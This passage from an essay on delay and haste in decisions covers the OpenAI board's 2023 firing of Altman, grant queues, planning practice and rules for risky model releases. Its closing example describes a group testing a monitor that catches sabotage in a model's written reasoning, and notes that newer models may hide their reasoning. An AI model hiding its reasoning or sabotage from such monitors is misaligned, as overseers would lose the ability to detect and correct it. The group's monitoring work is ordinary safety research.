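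The closest evidence for AI safety comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), in which models chose between pairs of safety research proposals. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The researchers could be wrong, but a group that let this model choose its agenda would be relying on predictions of expert preferences that are not much better than a coin toss.

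Baig and colleagues also found that agreement between researchers rose from 53% to 68% when they had discussed the proposals in pairs and felt strongly confident. Part of the rise comes from leaving out less confident judgements, so not all of it is due to discussion. But some disagreements came from one person misreading a proposal, which a short conversation can fix.

AI can still make reviews worthwhile that used to take too long. The research group's second week of review wasn't worth a week of everyone's time, but if an AI system could do it in an hour and find as much, the group should have it done every time. People would still have to check what it found. Checking 40 possible flaws at half an hour each would take 20 hours, so the group might ask for only the five most likely to change its decision.

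### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By 21 November it had agreed to take him back. The decision to fire him was abrupt, but Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member, testified in October 2025 that he had considered it for at least a year (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from a lawsuit by Elon Musk). He said he had been waiting until most of the board was not "obviously friendly" with Altman.

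Three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, discussed the matter with Sutskever, who wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Toner testified that the board fired Altman for a pattern of behaviour rather than any single act, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial. In one example from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and spoke of misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

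The directors acted in secret because they expected Altman to stop them. Toner said in a 2024 podcast, reported in *Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired*, that Altman would do everything in his power to undermine the board if he had any inkling of their plans. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He testified that he didn't send it to Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

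The staff's reaction surprised the board. Executives gave it a 30-minute ultimatum, and more than 500 of the 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever signed the letter too. He had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way".

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for a committee of OpenAI's new board, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the board fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale found the board had the authority to fire him, though his conduct didn't require it. It criticised the board for acting on "an abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns. This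 account comes from OpenAI itself, and Shivon Zilis, a former director, complained at the trial that the firm hadn't told the public what really happened.

Some of those involved have since made similar criticisms. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Much of his memo relied on Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he said it hadn't occurred to him to check several of the claims with the people they concerned. He now thinks secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", but also that Altman had created chaos and had at times deceived people (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Toner and McCauley still stood by the decision in 2024, according to BGR.

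The fear of a leak is a serious reason to question fewer people. If each witness had a 5% chance of alerting Altman, questioning four of them would have created a 19% chance of a leak. But the four directors could have done much of the missing preparation without witnesses. They could have asked one another how the staff and Microsoft would react, discussed what to do if employees threatened to leave, and prepared an explanation. Zvi points out in *OpenAI #12* that the board felt unable to reveal that its information came largely from Murati. The directors could have foreseen that problem, and a few evenings might have been enough to find a way round it.

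Altman got his job back within days, so in a narrow sense the decision to fire him was reversible. But Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats on the board, so they couldn't try again with better evidence. A more careful process might have failed too, but the directors had time to ask some obvious questions and apparently didn't.

### Grants that wait in a queue

AI safety funders have had the opposite problem. Applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes fairly small grants to researchers, have sometimes waited months for an answer, and people who ran the fund have acknowledged the delays. Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder now called Coefficient Giving, said when it looked back on 2024 that it thought it had been too slow to expand its spending on technical AI safety.

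Much of the wait for a grant may be time in a queue. A fund might receive 20 applications a week and have part-time staff who can spend 60 hours a week reading them. If each application takes four hours, the staff can read 15 a week, so the backlog grows by five a week. After 24 weeks, 120 applications are waiting, and a new applicant will wait eight weeks before anyone starts reading their application.

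The fund could review all 20 applications each week by spending three hours on each. It would probably do better to spend one hour on each of the ten easiest and five on each of the ten hardest, which also takes 60 hours. The difficult applications would then get more attention than before, and the queue would stop growing. The fund would need extra hours for a while to clear the backlog.

Much of the harm from waiting falls on the applicants. If 10% of the remaining good applicants take another job each month, 27% will have gone after three months. The fund may never learn this, because people who withdraw don't always explain why.

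Several funding schemes have tried to decide faster. Lightspeed Grants, run by Lightcone Infrastructure in 2023, used a short application form and a fast timetable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund let individual grantmakers give some applicants money before its main round finished. Manifund, a funding platform, gave selected people budgets to spend on their own judgement. Letting one person decide avoids the wait for a committee but removes a check on favouritism, so it suits small grants better than large ones.

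By 2026 the field had far more money, partly because of Anthropic's IPO, so a shortage of funds had become a weaker excuse for delay. But more money could lengthen the wait for grant decisions if it attracts applicants faster than funders hire people to assess them. Funders could help by publishing how long applicants wait and how many hours someone spends assessing each application. If an applicant waits eight weeks for four hours of assessment, the remedy is more staff or better sorting, because cutting the assessment time would barely shorten the wait.

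### Scrappiness and better plans

Grant applicants may complain that AI safety is slow, but in 2026 a critic who runs courses at one of the field's organisations argued that people in it had come to admire "scrappiness", meaning doing things quickly and just well enough, for its own sake. This made sense when an organisation was two people with little money. Many organisations are now running a programme for the third or fourth time, and still rely on procedures that nobody has written down. They then hire operations staff, who spend their time patching the same problems before each deadline. The pattern resembles the speed trap at Versity.

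Whether a better system is worth building depends on how often people will use it. If a course takes 100 hours to administer each time, and 150 hours of preparation would cut that to 30, the preparation saves time overall by the third run. It would waste 80 hours if the course runs only once more.

The critic also warned against overcorrecting. Some organisations carefully polish things that don't need it while leaving important systems fragile. This mistake may be harder to notice than scrappiness because it looks like good work. Before polishing something, a group could ask what would go wrong if it didn't. If a few readers would see an ugly chart, it should leave the chart alone.

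The *Rationality Research Report* by Raymond Arnold, who works at Lightcone Infrastructure, describes six weeks of experiments in training people to plan both better and faster. In one exercise, people work out their goals, write at least five plans that could achieve them, list what each plan assumes, roughly estimate its value and then improve it. Arnold thinks the hardest part is giving up a favourite plan for a much better one, and that this hurts less if the person already believes in several alternatives. Eisenhardt saw the same advantage in the computer firms that compared several options at once.

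Arnold started with long, deliberate practice but found it exhausting. Getting noticeably better at one set of physics puzzles took 40 hours over two weeks. He then looked for skills that people could learn in about a week and retain through weekly sessions over the next six to twelve months. He wanted the real-life planning exercise to make plans ten times better, but at that stage he had tried it with only three people, including himself, so there is no good evidence that it does. Writing five plans takes only an afternoon, though, so the exercise is worth trying before committing a year to one of them.

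### When failure is unrecoverable

For some decisions, a habit of acting quickly is dangerous however well people plan. William Saunders, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI for three years, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that people should fear "the costs of action, rather than the costs of inaction" where failure is unrecoverable. He has in mind decisions with some risk of disaster, such as releasing a powerful model.

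Saunders wants a company to make a written case before it takes such a risk. The case should count the harm to outsiders, examine the benefits as critically as the dangers, and go to independent reviewers. Benefits ten times as large as the risks might be enough, but 1.1 times wouldn't be, because the estimates could be badly wrong. If the true risk is five times the estimate, a benefit that looked ten times as large as the risk is still twice as large, but one that looked twice as large is much smaller than the risk.

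Saunders also ranks the evidence that a model is safe, with people's impression that it seems safe at the bottom and a case that scientists broadly accept, backed by testing, near the top. A company that finds dangerous behaviour and patches only that behaviour, without understanding its cause, hasn't done enough, because it doesn't know how many similar problems remain.

The obvious objection is that inaction can cause irreversible harm too. Suppose a company's new model could help hospitals find and fix weaknesses in their software before criminals get a similar model. If releasing it creates a 0.2% chance of an irreversible disaster and withholding it creates a 0.5% chance, the company should release it. A board also takes a risk by keeping a chief executive it doesn't trust. Saunders partly allows for this by counting uses of AI that reduce risk among the benefits of a release.

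His principle still has two good arguments behind it. First, people who want to release a model usually gain from doing so, which makes them likely to exaggerate the danger of waiting. Second, a company can still release a model after waiting a month, but can't get it back after letting anyone download it. This second argument, as with any irreversible choice, depends on learning something before the chance to act disappears. So the company should ask which option leaves more room to correct a mistake. In the hospital example, it could first give the model to a few hundred trusted defenders, which would provide much of the protection without an irreversible release.

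Releasing a model is the decision that most deserves long deliberation, provided the company spends the time on tests that could stop the release. If it spends another month without running new tests or consulting new reviewers, it only delays the release.

### Signs of paralysis and haste

A group can often recognise paralysis or haste without working out what is lost through delay. The table gives five signs, each with a way to check it and an innocent explanation.

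| Sign | How to check | When it may be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysis: no finding would change the choice | Ask each member to write one down | The group is waiting for legal permission |
| Paralysis: the same options keep returning | Compare the notes of the last three meetings | New evidence has revived an old option |
| Paralysis: nobody has set a date | Ask who will decide, and when | Nothing is waiting for the decision |
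| Haste: nobody compared an alternative | Ask for the second-best option and why it lost | An experienced person recognises a familiar problem |
| Haste: the deadline has no source | Ask who set it and what happens the day after | The harm is growing quickly without any fixed date |

The first sign is the most reliable, because further information then has no value. People can cheat by inventing a finding that will never arrive, so they should also say how and when they expect to get it. The second sign is weaker, but a group that returns to the same two options for a third time should need less evidence to choose between them than it did at first.

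A decision can be both delayed and rushed, and the delay doesn't make it any more careful. For example, a funder may leave an application for ten weeks without setting a date for a decision, then approve it in an afternoon because the applicant has another job offer.

### One decision from start to finish

The ten-person research group has spent six months improving a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and looks for signs of sabotage. One member thinks newer models will hide more of their reasoning, and wants the group to switch to a method that examines a model's internal activity. The group expects to have about a year left. It has argued about this at two meetings, and both times agreed to think about it more.

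At the third meeting, the group gives three members ten working days to find out more while the other seven carry on. Their investigation has to improve the rest of the year's work by only about 1.2% to be worthwhile. Before the three begin, all ten members write down whether they prefer to keep everyone on the monitor, move four people to the new method, or move everyone. They also write down what would change their minds, and nearly all of them name how well the monitor works on the newest models.

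The three reviewers start with that test because it takes three days and could settle the question. The group agrees in advance how to use the result. If the monitor catches at least 80% of planted sabotage, everyone stays. If it catches between 40% and 80%, four people move, and below 40% everyone does. If the result is missing or unclear on the tenth day, the default is for two people to try the new method for six weeks, because the trial is easy to undo and the group will learn something from it.

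The monitor catches 62%. The reviewers repeat the test four times and get results from 57% to 66%, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap from 80%. On the sixth day the group moves four people. Two members would still have preferred to move everyone, and say so before agreeing to support the choice.

The group then writes down that it will reopen the decision if the monitor catches less than 40% on any newly released model, or if, by the end of week 12, the new method hasn't caught anything that the monitor misses. One member is responsible for running both checks. In week 5, somebody suggests going back to the old plan because progress feels slow. Neither condition has been met, so the group spends two minutes on the suggestion and goes back to work.
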